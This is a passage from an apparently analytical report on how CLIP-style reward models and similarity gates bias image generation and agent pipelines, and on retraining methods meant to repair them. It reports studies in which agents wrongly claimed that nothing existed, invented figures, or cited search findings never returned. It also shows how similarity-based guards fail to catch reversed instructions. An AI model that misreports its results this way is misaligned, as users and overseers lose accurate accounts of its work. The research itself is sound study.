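Here ε is the noise, *p* the prompt, G the generator and R the reward model. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in the noise that raises the bracketed total fastest, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator expects, and λ sets the weight of the reward. If R is plain CLIP similarity, each step moves the picture a little closer to the prompt.

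Many developers instead use reward models trained on people's choices. For PickScore, users of a web app typed prompts and picked the better of two images. CLIP was then trained to score the chosen image higher for the prompt than the rejected one. HPS also started from CLIP, while ImageReward started from BLIP, another image-text model. In PickScore and HPS, closeness between a picture and a prompt therefore depends both on how people caption images and on which images the raters liked.

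Preference training is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the 18 open-weight generators on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had some form of preference training, three had none, and they couldn't tell from the documentation for the other five.

### More skin and whiter faces

*Bias at the End of the Score* used ReNO with three image generators to see what reward models change besides quality. One experiment prompted for full-body photographs of people doing ordinary things, such as eating pizza or riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that an NSFW classifier rated non-neutral, on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin, measured without that classifier, increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

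The other experiment tested whether optimisation changes who appears in the image. The researchers searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor", and then optimised that noise for a reward. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2 per cent of the images of non-White people into images of White people, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for plain CLIP.

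These percentages depend on two CLIP models. The team used one to find the starting noise and the other to classify race, by comparing each picture with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The team also deliberately chose unusual starting noise, since the generators rarely produced such people from a neutral prompt, so almost any disturbance might have sent the pictures back towards the generator's usual output. To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of λ so that each step lowered the reward, and the people in the pictures mostly kept their race. If disturbance alone had caused the change, lowering the reward should have caused it too.

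The study also scored matched sets of faces that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so a link between White faces and good qualities can't by itself explain the ranking. For occupations, the reward models tended to score women higher in jobs that US labour statistics show are done mostly by women, and men higher in jobs done mostly by men. Co-occurrence in captions would predict this pattern.

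### Fidelity or demographics?

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) offers a different explanation for some of these score differences. Comparing pictures of different people mixes the effect of skin colour with the effects of lighting, pose and the quirks of the generator. Xu instead made the skin slightly lighter or darker in 210 real photographs of faces and changed nothing else.

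The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore gave the original photographs the highest scores, and scores fell whether the skin became lighter or darker. Applying the same change to everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so both models seem to penalise altering the photograph rather than a particular skin colour. On computer-generated faces, however, the aesthetics predictor appeared to favour darker skin strongly. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions darkened the chosen face by about one level on a standard six-level scale of skin types. That shift disappeared on real faces, so an audit using only generated faces would have reported a large bias that the real photographs don't support.

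This is a serious warning about method, but it explains less of the earlier results than the paper's title suggests. The pattern did not hold for HPS or ImageReward, the two models that turned the most people White. Even PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, which is odd for a model that rewards fidelity. Lightening someone's skin doesn't change their hair or features, and Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the findings about race.

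The distinction between real and generated faces matters less for reward models than for other uses, because a reward model that steers a generator scores generated pictures. If its score responds to the way the generator renders dark skin, a user who asks for a doctor still gets a different picture of a doctor. Knowing that the cause is a rendering artefact would help an engineer fix the problem, but it wouldn't reduce the effect on the user.

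### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues looked for the bias in the human choices themselves. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive as better images. They did this even when the instructions asked about image quality, and the effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

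The researchers then edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and measured how each change affected the scores for the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference-trained models, ranging from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. It ranked fourth, at 0.30, for ImageReward, whose rater instructions put the least weight on personal taste. Editing one attribute can change others by accident, but Mannering and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and the newest HPS model's scores on unedited photographs.

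Plain CLIP showed no such pattern. Its scores fell with heavy make-up (−0.33) and lipstick (−0.31) and rose as faces became more male (0.28). "Marking" could explain this, if captions name women's gender more often than men's. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's results, but its scores tended in the opposite direction from CLIP's, rising with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and falling with a moustache. This is consistent with the over-representation of women that Taylor and colleagues found.

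Preference training can also override the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", a separate model rated the results 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation with HPSv2.1, a reward that was supposed to improve the match between picture and prompt, the rating was 0.87.

### How much to blame CLIP's geometry

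Many of the scorers are built on CLIP, but the evidence on gender suggests that these faults have at least one other source besides CLIP's original embedding space. Plain CLIP favours male faces for a neutral caption, and when *Bias at the End of the Score* optimised pictures for plain CLIP, more than a quarter of the women turned into men. HPSv2.1 started from CLIP but had the opposite effect in Mannering and colleagues' tests, where 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. The prompts were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a bias that reverses after preference training can't simply have been inherited from CLIP.

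It is less clear whether the racial shift comes from CLIP or from preference training. Plain CLIP already turned about a third of the people of other races White, so preference training may have strengthened a tendency already present in HPS. But ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP, made this change nearly as often as HPS. HPS may also have had a stronger effect on the images because ReNO gives each reward its own weight and the scores run on different scales. Researchers could separate the two sources by optimising the same noise with HPS and with the exact CLIP model it started from, stopping each run once the picture had changed by the same amount.

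The bias toward attractive faces more likely comes from the raters than from CLIP. A company that replaced CLIP with a less biased encoder but trained it on the same raters' choices would probably still end up with a reward model that favours attractive faces. Rewording the instructions to raters might reduce that bias, but it would not change the score of 0.28 that CLIP gave the astronaut's true caption.

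## Similarity gates inside agentic systems

An agentic system works through a task in many steps, and a similarity score can influence most of them. Suppose a midwife asks her clinic's AI assistant for a breastfeeding leaflet, using text based on the clinic's guidelines and photographs from its picture library. She sees only her request and the finished leaflet, but the system may compare embeddings at seven points in between, and a mistake at any of them could change what she gets.

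| Step | Embeddings it compares | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | The request and earlier requests | She gets last week's leaflet on bottle-feeding |
| Routing | The request and a list of topics | A model for booking appointments handles the request |
| Memory | The current step and past steps | The agent copies a leaflet that the clinic withdrew |
| Retrieval | The request and guideline passages | An outdated passage ranks above the current one |
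| Duplicate removal | The passages and each other | The agent drops a passage that corrects another |
| Image screening | The photographs and "nudity" | The breastfeeding photographs disappear |
| Output check | The draft and the guidelines | A draft that reverses some advice passes |

Few agents would have all seven, and developers can handle each step in other ways, but existing software uses similarity for all of these jobs. Some of the comparisons determine the outcome without a language model. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that directs requests to different models, and gives a cache threshold of 0.92. At that setting, 60 to 80 per cent of reworded requests matched a stored one, and the system returned the stored answer immediately. In an agentic system described in *SemanticALLI* (2026), 194 of 500 prompts matched an earlier prompt at a threshold of 0.90. *Neural Router*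 (2026) describes another framework, which sorts users' messages into preset categories by embedding distance and triggers a fixed action for each.

Agents also find memories mainly by similarity, according to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025), on the assumption that similar memories are relevant. For example, the screen-operating agent in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) uses CLIP's encoders to pick the five remembered steps most similar to its current one.

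### A railway assistant with two thresholds

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds of a system that engineers have tested at work. The system answers questions about European train-control specifications. It handles only text and isn't a full agent, but it has two similarity gates. When an engineer asks a question, the system retrieves passages from the specifications and averages their cosine similarities to the question. If the average is below 0.3, the engineer gets a standard refusal. Otherwise a language model writes an answer, which the system rejects if its average similarity to the same passages is below 0.5.

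A system that averages similarity scores can refuse to answer even when it has retrieved the right passage. Suppose it retrieves three passages whose cosine similarities to the question are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10, and the first contains the answer. The average is 0.28, so the system refuses.

The researchers don't report how often this happens, but in the first of three test rounds, five users asked 108 questions and complained that the system sometimes refused unnecessarily. The team then added keyword search to the retrieval step and rewrote the language model's instructions, and the testers saw an improvement. Better retrieved passages could explain the improvement, since the first gate scores the passages as much as the question.

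The second gate should stop invented answers, but the testers still saw some in the second round when the retrieved passages had little to do with the question. An invented answer can get through the gate if it stays on the subject. For example, if a specification forbids a driver to pass a signal and the answer permits it, the two texts will share nearly all their words.

### An audit of cosine gates

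An audit from August 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), tested this kind of reversal on gates that compare two texts and treat a high cosine as a sign that they mean the same thing. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, includes a filter that treats documents as duplicates at 0.95. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, has a grader that accepts an answer if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. A working agent system had a "drift guard" to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it raised an alarm only when the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias also checked 11 of 36 other places in public code that looked like such gates. Nine of the 11 were, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

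People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. An original and its reversal typically shared about 72 per cent of their combined distinct words, compared with about 6 per cent for an original and a faithful restatement. A similarity score that mostly reflects wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

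To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a matched set in which each of 20 original sentences has four variants. An invented example for "Keep the door locked during the test" could look like this:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Keep the door locked throughout the test | Nobody should be able to get in while you run the experiment |
| Opposite meaning | Keep the door unlocked during the test | People must be able to walk in while you run the experiment |

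Frias ran the resulting 80 pairs through nine encoder configurations and measured how often a pair with the same meaning had a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings. Guessing would give 0.5. With wording held constant, the encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815. Carelessly comparing only the reversals in similar wording with the restatements in different wording gave exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases and at most 0.04 in the rest. The encoders do register meaning, but differences in wording easily outweigh it. Frias admits to having twice drawn a false headline conclusion from the careless comparison.

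The next test applied five thresholds from real software to every encoder on both of the audit's tasks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-meaning pairs that a gate approves and the share of opposite pairs that it stops. A gate that approves everything scores 0.5. The median of the 90 results was 0.525, and the best was 0.700. The median may slightly understate how well gates in actual use perform, because it includes combinations of encoder and threshold that perhaps nobody has chosen. A threshold of 0.30 will approve nearly everything if an encoder's cosines rarely fall that low.

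That excuse doesn't apply to the drift guard, which Frias tested with its own encoder and threshold. The threshold was 0.60, and all 56 changes of meaning scored at least 0.832, so the guard caught none of them. One turned an instruction to "withhold" a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to "administer" it, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful ones. Even a threshold tuned on the test data had a balanced accuracy below 0.58. The cosine did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities, which in a clinic could mean a changed dose.

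The toolkits made similar errors on Frias's texts. The LlamaIndex grader accepted 42.5 to 85 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When two documents contradicted each other, LangChain's filter discarded one as a duplicate 20 to 90 per cent of the time. None of the four developer test suites that Frias checked contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, so they could not have revealed the problem.

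### Better encoders and the limits of the audit

The strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, did much better than the one in the drift guard. They scored between 0.79 and 0.90 when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. But a gate needs one threshold for all texts, and the best threshold moved by a median of 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording.

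Putting mxbai into the guard left it no better than chance. A gate that also considered shared words scored 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533 on another from a separate writing session. A classifier trained to detect contradictions dropped similarly, from 0.831 to 0.533. A team that tested either repair only on its own texts would have thought it worked.

The audit is small, with ten pairs per task for each combination of wording and meaning. One annotator labeled the pairs, and one language model wrote the texts in the style of short software and clinical instructions. Frias tested only one working system end to end, and tested the toolkits at their default settings outside any product. The audit leaves little doubt that this guard failed, but it can't show how common such failures are.

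### From text to images

The audit tested only text, so applying its findings to image gates is an inference. The general point, that a cosine can respond to something other than what the gate is meant to check, fits the evidence that CLIP-style models handle word order and negation badly. The audit's numbers don't apply to images, because a photograph shares no wording with the word "nudity" and can't be reversed by changing one word. An equivalent test would need matched pictures in which either the violence or the setting changes, but not both.

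There seems to be no published audit of image gates inside deployed agents. The closest studies test the filters of commercial models and image generators, and those filters may not use similarity. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) compared how image editors treat safe and unsafe pictures. In the sexual category, the GPT editor allowed 60.4 per cent of safe pictures and 14.8 per cent of unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9 per cent of safe pictures and 68.1 per cent of unsafe ones. An agent that relied on this editor to screen pictures would have some protection against sexual content, but it would block unsafe hate pictures no more often than safe ones.

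Filters also differ between providers. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of the emotions that pictures evoke, GPT-4.1 refused only sexually explicit images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused gore, including accident victims and predators eating their prey. An agent working for a wildlife charity might lose pictures because its developer switched models. The filters built into the five generators in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) let through 95 to 99 per cent of harmful content specific to one culture, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for the comparison prompts.

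*CURA* (2026) comes closest to counting the agent failures that a filter causes. A computer-using agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and the model provider's content filter caused one of those failures. A password and some words about a jail-escape test in the on-screen text had triggered the filter. When the software resent the same content, the filter blocked it again.

### Does a biased embedding space bias the outcome?

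If an agent does use a CLIP-style gate, the biases in CLIP's embedding space might affect which pictures appear in the midwife's leaflet. Two 2025 studies appear to disagree about whether such biases carry through.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another image-text model. In one experiment, they took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and calculated how much closer each portrait's embedding was to those of 25 positive words than to those of 25 negative ones. They then took about 20,000 sentences, each built around a single word, retrieved the 500 nearest to each portrait, and averaged people's ratings of how positive those words were. Finally, they compared how the two measures ranked the portraits. Across 114 analyses of this general kind,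 the average rank correlation was 0.83. The models associated Black women most strongly with negative content, followed by Black men.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because both measures use cosines from the same embedding space. The researchers argue that the correlation isn't trivial, since its strength varies by group. In one test of BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. For a gate, the unavoidable part is the worrying one, because a gate decides by comparing a cosine with a threshold, so bias in the cosine directly affects the decision.

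In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to a model that relies on it for visual information. They took ten CLIP models with similar general performance but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model through a small trained network. The combined models then answered questions about pictures and wrote captions. Across 28 comparisons, the researchers found no significant correlation between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the combined models. The strongest correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

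Their explanation is that the language model stayed fixed, so training had to fit every CLIP model's output to the same space. The average similarity between the ten models' spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994, which left little of the original difference between them.

The two results are compatible, because one study used CLIP's embeddings directly and the other retrained what came after them. Text-only models may follow a similar pattern. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that bias carried over when developers only prompted a language model, whereas earlier studies of models with further training had mostly found little transfer. An agent can contain both arrangements, for example if a CLIP gate selects photographs by raw cosine similarity and a language model then views those photographs through an adapted encoder. Even a perfectly fair language model couldn't restore the photographs the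 gate had removed.

General bias scores would also be a poor guide for a clinic that wanted a less biased encoder. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models on a whole collection of photographs and on clusters within it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

### What the reasoning model never receives

The language model that plans the leaflet works only with what the gates let through. If the image gate removes every breastfeeding photograph without reporting it, the model receives the same empty list it would get from a library that had no such photographs.

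*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to misleading empty results from commercial databases, not from similarity gates. Some of these databases return nothing, with no error message, if a search term isn't in their vocabulary. One found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". In 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, the agent wrongly told the user that nothing existed in 41 per cent of cases, and did so without hedging in 28 per cent. In 12 per cent it invented a figure. Agents tried another search term in only 11 of the runs, and none of those attempts found the missing data. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used for the tests, though their results are unfavourable to the databases on it.

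Ranked retrieval has the opposite fault of always returning something. For *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took an index of Wikipedia, removed the passages that answered certain questions, and had agents search it. Their search tool matched keywords, but a tool that ranks by embeddings would also return its nearest passages, even if they were poor matches. When the tool returned its usual list of passages, three of the agents said 24.4 per cent of the time that they didn't know the answer. When it instead reported that it had found no reliable results, they said so 83.7 per cent of the time, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 per cent. A mild warning above the usual passages had almost no effect.

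Not every agent responded this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory after the refusal, and were right on 39 per cent of the questions. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never reported that it could not answer. In 72 per cent of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included findings that the tool had never returned.

A search tool also has trouble detecting its own failures. A simple detector, set to wrongly refuse at most about 5 per cent of answerable questions, caught only 16 per cent of the unanswerable ones in one dataset and 37 per cent in another. An image gate could report its blocks much more easily, because the software can record every photograph it removes.

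### How small error rates add up

Suppose every check in a task wrongly blocks a share *p* of acceptable items, and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false block in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With ten checks per task, a false-block rate of 1 per cent per check affects about 10 per cent of tasks, and a rate of 5 per cent affects about 40 per cent.

The effect can be far worse for some subjects than for others. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's detector flagged 18.5 per cent of ordinary pictures of women and 0.7 per cent of ordinary pictures of men. At these rates, an agent that screened ten pictures would lose at least one about 87 per cent of the time if they showed women and 7 per cent of the time if they showed men.

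The formula counts tasks with at least one false block, but many of those will still turn out well. For example, losing one photograph out of forty hardly matters. Still, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the agent completed fewer safe tasks with guards that raised more false alarms on those tasks.

Real checks are also rarely independent. If ten gates use the same encoder, a photograph that one wrongly blocks will probably fail at the others too. If all ten make exactly the same errors, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent affects only 5 per cent of tasks, but those tasks fail however often the agent retries, as the computer-using agent's task did.

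An early mistake can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that in 20 to 48 per cent of failures on three agent benchmarks, the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that faulty records in an agent's memory also affect its work on later tasks, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines how such errors can get into the new lessons an agent writes for itself. If the midwife's agent records that the library has no breastfeeding photographs, it may not look for them next time.

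### Can later components correct a gate?

Sometimes a low-compute gate doesn't have to be accurate, because a more capable model checks its output. The cache in *KGCache* (2026) stores the background facts for a question instead of the finished answer. When a similar question arrives, the language model uses those facts to write a new answer. The stored facts often didn't fully match what the new question needed, but at the chosen thresholds the system's F1 score stayed within 1.2 points of its score without a cache.

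A cache that stores finished answers has no such safeguard. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a cache that stores "the Matterhorn" as the answer to a question about the tallest mountain in the Alps. Anyone who asks the same question gets this wrong answer, even though the match is perfect. Stricter thresholds help only to a point, because if a wrong match has a higher cosine than a right one, every threshold that admits the right one also admits the wrong one. Such cases are common because an added condition, such as "for mothers of twins", can change the correct answer while hardly moving the embedding.

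*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that the cosines of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. Having a language model check each match would catch more errors, but it would add the delay the cache is meant to avoid. The cache in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) guarantees a maximum error rate by learning a separate threshold for each stored entry, so it could reuse answers for only a few per cent of requests.

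More importantly, a later component can examine only what it receives, so it can correct many of a gate's false passes but not its false blocks, unless the agent has another route to the blocked item. For example, the language model may detect a forbidden photograph that the gate let through and leave it out of the leaflet, but it can't examine a permitted photograph that the gate blocked.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) gives the agents it tests such a route. The ordinary tools don't return certain facts however often the agent asks, but a separate tool returns them on request. The agent still has to suspect that something is missing and decide to use that tool. *GroundEval* (2026) tests whether an agent searches all the expected places before it says that something didn't happen.

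### Resemblance and permission

Even an encoder that measured resemblance perfectly couldn't determine what an agent is allowed to do. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that two customers who report a double charge in different words should both reach the billing department, but that the topic doesn't show whether a case is routine or a complex dispute. Nor does the topic show whether the customer is entitled to a refund. Similarly, according to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a remembered step can be relevant and have worked before, yet be wrong for the current task.

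Guards that rely on similarity can also block authorised work. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) found that one such guard mostly erred by flagging permitted file and log operations that looked like steps from harmful runs. Similarly, the midwife has a good reason to use her breastfeeding photographs, even though they resemble pictures that people caption with "nudity".

The gate can also pass an image that should not be printed. Suppose the library contains a portrait of a fully dressed mother who agreed to its use in her medical file but not in print. The gate passes the portrait because its embedding is far from that of "nudity", yet it blocks a breastfeeding photograph whose subject signed a release for this leaflet. No encoder could correct this from the pictures alone, because the agent needs the clinic's consent records. vLLM Semantic Router handles access rights with a comparable separation.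 It uses embeddings to match requests to topics, but a separate signal based on the user's role determines which models that person may use.

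## Changing the geometry or replacing the gate

Consent records can't correct an encoder that places ordinary pictures of women too close to sexual words. Researchers have tried to repair encoders by retraining them on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, removing part of each embedding, and adding moral labels to the training data. Others have replaced the similarity score with a model that reads a written policy. Someone has to decide what each repair should aim for.

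### Redirecting unsafe content

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained CLIP to ignore content they considered unsafe. Safe-CLIP is meant to give a violent sentence almost the same embedding that the original CLIP gives to a cleaned-up version of it. If *t*\* is the unsafe sentence, c(*t*\*) the cleaned-up version, T₀ the original text encoder and T the new one, the aim is

T(*t*\*) ≈ T(c(*t*\*)) ≈ T₀(c(*t*\*))

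The image encoder is trained to do the same for pictures. Two parts of the training loss pull unsafe items towards their safe counterparts. Two others keep safe items near their original positions, so that an image generator built on the original CLIP still works with the new one.

The method needs a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. No such dataset existed, so the team generated one. They defined "unsafe" by 20 categories from earlier work, including hate, cruelty, theft, weapons, nudity and blood, with no stated exceptions for medicine or breastfeeding. They used 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, some written by a language model, to train Llama 2 to make captions unsafe. Llama 2 then rewrote captions of everyday photographs, and an image generator illustrated the results. This produced about 165,000 sets of four. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1 per cent of the "unsafe"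 sentences as unsafe for work, so by its standard about a fifth were mislabelled.

The retraining changed search results. When Poppi and colleagues mixed real nude photographs with 10,000 other images and searched with unsafe sentences, a nude photograph came first 57.1 per cent of the time with CLIP and 8.4 per cent with Safe-CLIP. The retraining worked much less well for pictures of harm and unfairness from the Socio-Moral Image Database. When these pictures were the queries, an unsafe sentence came first 41.4 per cent of the time with CLIP and 34.5 per cent with Safe-CLIP.

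The benefit also depended on who wrote the prompts. Using Safe-CLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion reduced the share of images that two classifiers flagged from 26.2 to 3.6 per cent for prompts from the team's own dataset, but only from 35.7 to 22.2 per cent for prompts written by users of image generators.

Redirection suits a search engine or an image generator, but not a gate. If a photograph of an assault gets the embedding of a peaceful street scene, a filter for "violence" will let it through.

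### A nearer safe counterpart

Redirection also damaged CLIP's general ability, and *SafeR-CLIP* attributes part of the damage to badly matched pairs. One sentence about a gun on a table next to a child had a safe counterpart about a cake next to some fruit. SafeR-CLIP discards the assigned counterpart and uses the original CLIP to find the nearest safe caption in the whole dataset. For the gun, this was a caption about a child at a table with some food. For an unsafe image *v*\*, its unsafe caption *t*\* and the nearest safe caption *t̂*, one part of the loss is

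ln( 1 + exp( cos(*v*\*, *t*\*) − cos(*v*\*, *t̂*) ) )

This falls as the image moves away from the unsafe caption and towards the safe one. Safe-CLIP's loss also pushed the image away from every other safe caption in the batch, including ones that would have suited it.

*SafeR-CLIP* retrained Safe-CLIP under its own settings, so the Safe-CLIP results differ from the original ones. The last two columns show how often an unsafe caption retrieved the matching safe picture first.

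| Model | Average accuracy, 11 general tests | Safe picture first, Safe-CLIP's data | Safe picture first, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| CLIP retrained on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 35.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 27.9% | 79.5% |

SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP had lost. In the second row, retraining on safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's remaining 14-point loss probably comes from training on a narrow dataset and only half from redirection. The 79.5 per cent somewhat overstates SafeR-CLIP's performance, because the team built the new benchmark from pairs with closely matching captions, and their method redirects to the closest caption. On Safe-CLIP's own data, SafeR-CLIP beat Safe-CLIP by only 0.8 points when the query was an unsafe image.

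Safe-CLIP relied on a language model's rewriting to determine which safe scene should replace an unsafe one. SafeR-CLIP uses the original CLIP's distances instead, so any bias in those distances can affect the replacement.

### Removing a direction

Debiasing methods try to stop an embedding from depending on a person's group. Suppose a vector *b* of length 1 points from pictures of men towards pictures of women. Projection removes the part of an embedding *v* that lies along *b*:

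*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*b*)*b*

In an invented two-dimensional example, let *b* be (0, 1) and let the phrase "a doctor" have the embedding (0.8, −0.6). A photograph of a male doctor has the same embedding, and one of a female doctor has (0.8, 0.6). The phrase has a cosine of 1 with the man's photograph and 0.28 with the woman's. Projection removes the phrase's component along *b*, which is −0.6, and leaves (0.8, 0). The phrase then has a cosine of 0.8 with both photographs.

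Projection treats every phrase this way, including phrases that should depend on gender. If "a mother" starts at (0.8, 0.6), it ends up at (0.8, 0), no closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. Somebody also has to choose the words or photographs that define *b*, and a line between two groups leaves out non-binary people.

Correcting only the text embeddings takes little computation, because a filter compares many pictures with only a few phrases. But this can't help LAION's NSFW detector, which doesn't use text embeddings, and it may not help much elsewhere if the bias is mostly in the image encoder. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one encoder at a time to find out which contributes more to the bias. They used celebrity photographs that they classed as going against gender stereotypes, based on ratings of fringes, smiles, beards, age and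 glasses. They then compared how accurately the model identified the gender of men and women at work.

For pictures of one person, retraining CLIP's image encoder reduced the gap from 0.06 to zero, while retraining its text encoder reduced it only to 0.05. For pictures of two people, the original gap was 0.24 by the paper's accuracy figures, although the paper prints 0.30. Retraining the image encoder reduced it to 0.08, and retraining the text encoder reduced it to 0.17. In PaliGemma 2, a Google model that writes text about pictures, the text side appeared to be the larger source of the gap, so a developer would have to test each model.

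A small gap can also mean that the model does badly for both men and women. Kavuri and colleagues also tried subtracting the changes that CLIP's text encoder had learned from stereotypical pictures. This gave a gap of 0.08 for pictures of two people, but the model was right for only 10 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women. Even the better results may come partly from training on faces, which improves gender recognition without necessarily removing the link between gender and occupation.

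### Correcting only some searches

In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose correcting a search only when people's demographic group seems to affect it. Their system finds the best match for a query, then compares how close that match is to the query and to a set of demographic descriptions. If the difference is below 0.02, the system briefly retrains the encoder to favour both good matches and an even mix of groups. Otherwise it favours good matches only. It resets the encoder after each query.

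They compared this with a projection method on three collections of photographs of people. Skew measures how over-represented the most common gender is among the 1,000 photographs nearest a neutral query.

| Method | Skew, UTKFace | Skew, FairFace | Skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| Projection | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| Selective correction | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 70.4% |

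Projection lowered accuracy by 3 points and made one of the three skews worse. A separate test on age supports correcting selectively. Applying the new correction to every query gave a skew of 0.149 and an ImageNet accuracy of 54.0 per cent, while applying it selectively gave almost the same skew, 0.151, and an accuracy of 70.4 per cent. Accuracy rose above CLIP's original level mostly because the method used a larger CLIP model as a guide. With a guide of the same size, accuracy was 68.7 per cent. On FACET, though, selective correction changed almost nothing for age.

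The repair is also slow. A query took 4.5 milliseconds with ordinary CLIP, 111 when the repair system made no correction and 467 when it did. The system also has its own similarity gate, with a threshold of 0.02. The gate separated collections of pictures of people from ImageNet almost perfectly, which is an easy test, but it missed some pictures of people in which an object dominated the scene.

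Han and colleagues acknowledge that an even split may not suit every task. Content filtering is a good example. Suppose 80 of every 100 forbidden uploads show women. A filter that had to flag equal numbers of women and men would either pass forbidden pictures of women or block harmless pictures of men. A better target would be to wrongly block harmless pictures of women and men at equal rates, but nobody can measure those rates without first defining what is forbidden.

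### Training with moral labels

In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) took the opposite approach to Safe-CLIP, which they call "counterproductive for moral classification" because it hides the distinctions they want to keep. Their labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgments rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An image can show a virtue, a vice or neither for each concern. For example, a rescue might show the virtue of care, and a beating the corresponding vice.

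MoralCLIP keeps CLIP's usual loss and adds a second one, which pulls the similarity of an image and a text towards the overlap between their moral labels. If the image has the set of labels A and the text has B, the target is

2 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1

The target is 1 for identical label sets and −1 for sets with no labels in common. If an image is labeled care and loyalty and a text is labeled only care, they share one of two labels, so the target is 0.

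Before this training, Condez and colleagues found pictures of virtue, vice and neither mixed throughout CLIP's space. The little grouping they saw probably arose because CLIP already placed pictures of weapons, or of animals, close together. When they searched for pictures that shared a moral label with a query, the average precision rose from 42.1 out of 100 with CLIP to 71.7 with MoralCLIP. Training on the same pictures and captions without the labels reached only 43.0, so most of the gain came from the labels. The groups still overlapped heavily after training, with their separation rising from 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1.

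One search shows how the new distances change the results. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned pictures of people working together, a conversation and a companionable dog. A filter for cruelty in general might benefit from MoralCLIP's embedding space, but a filter for particular acts could lose the literal detail it needs.

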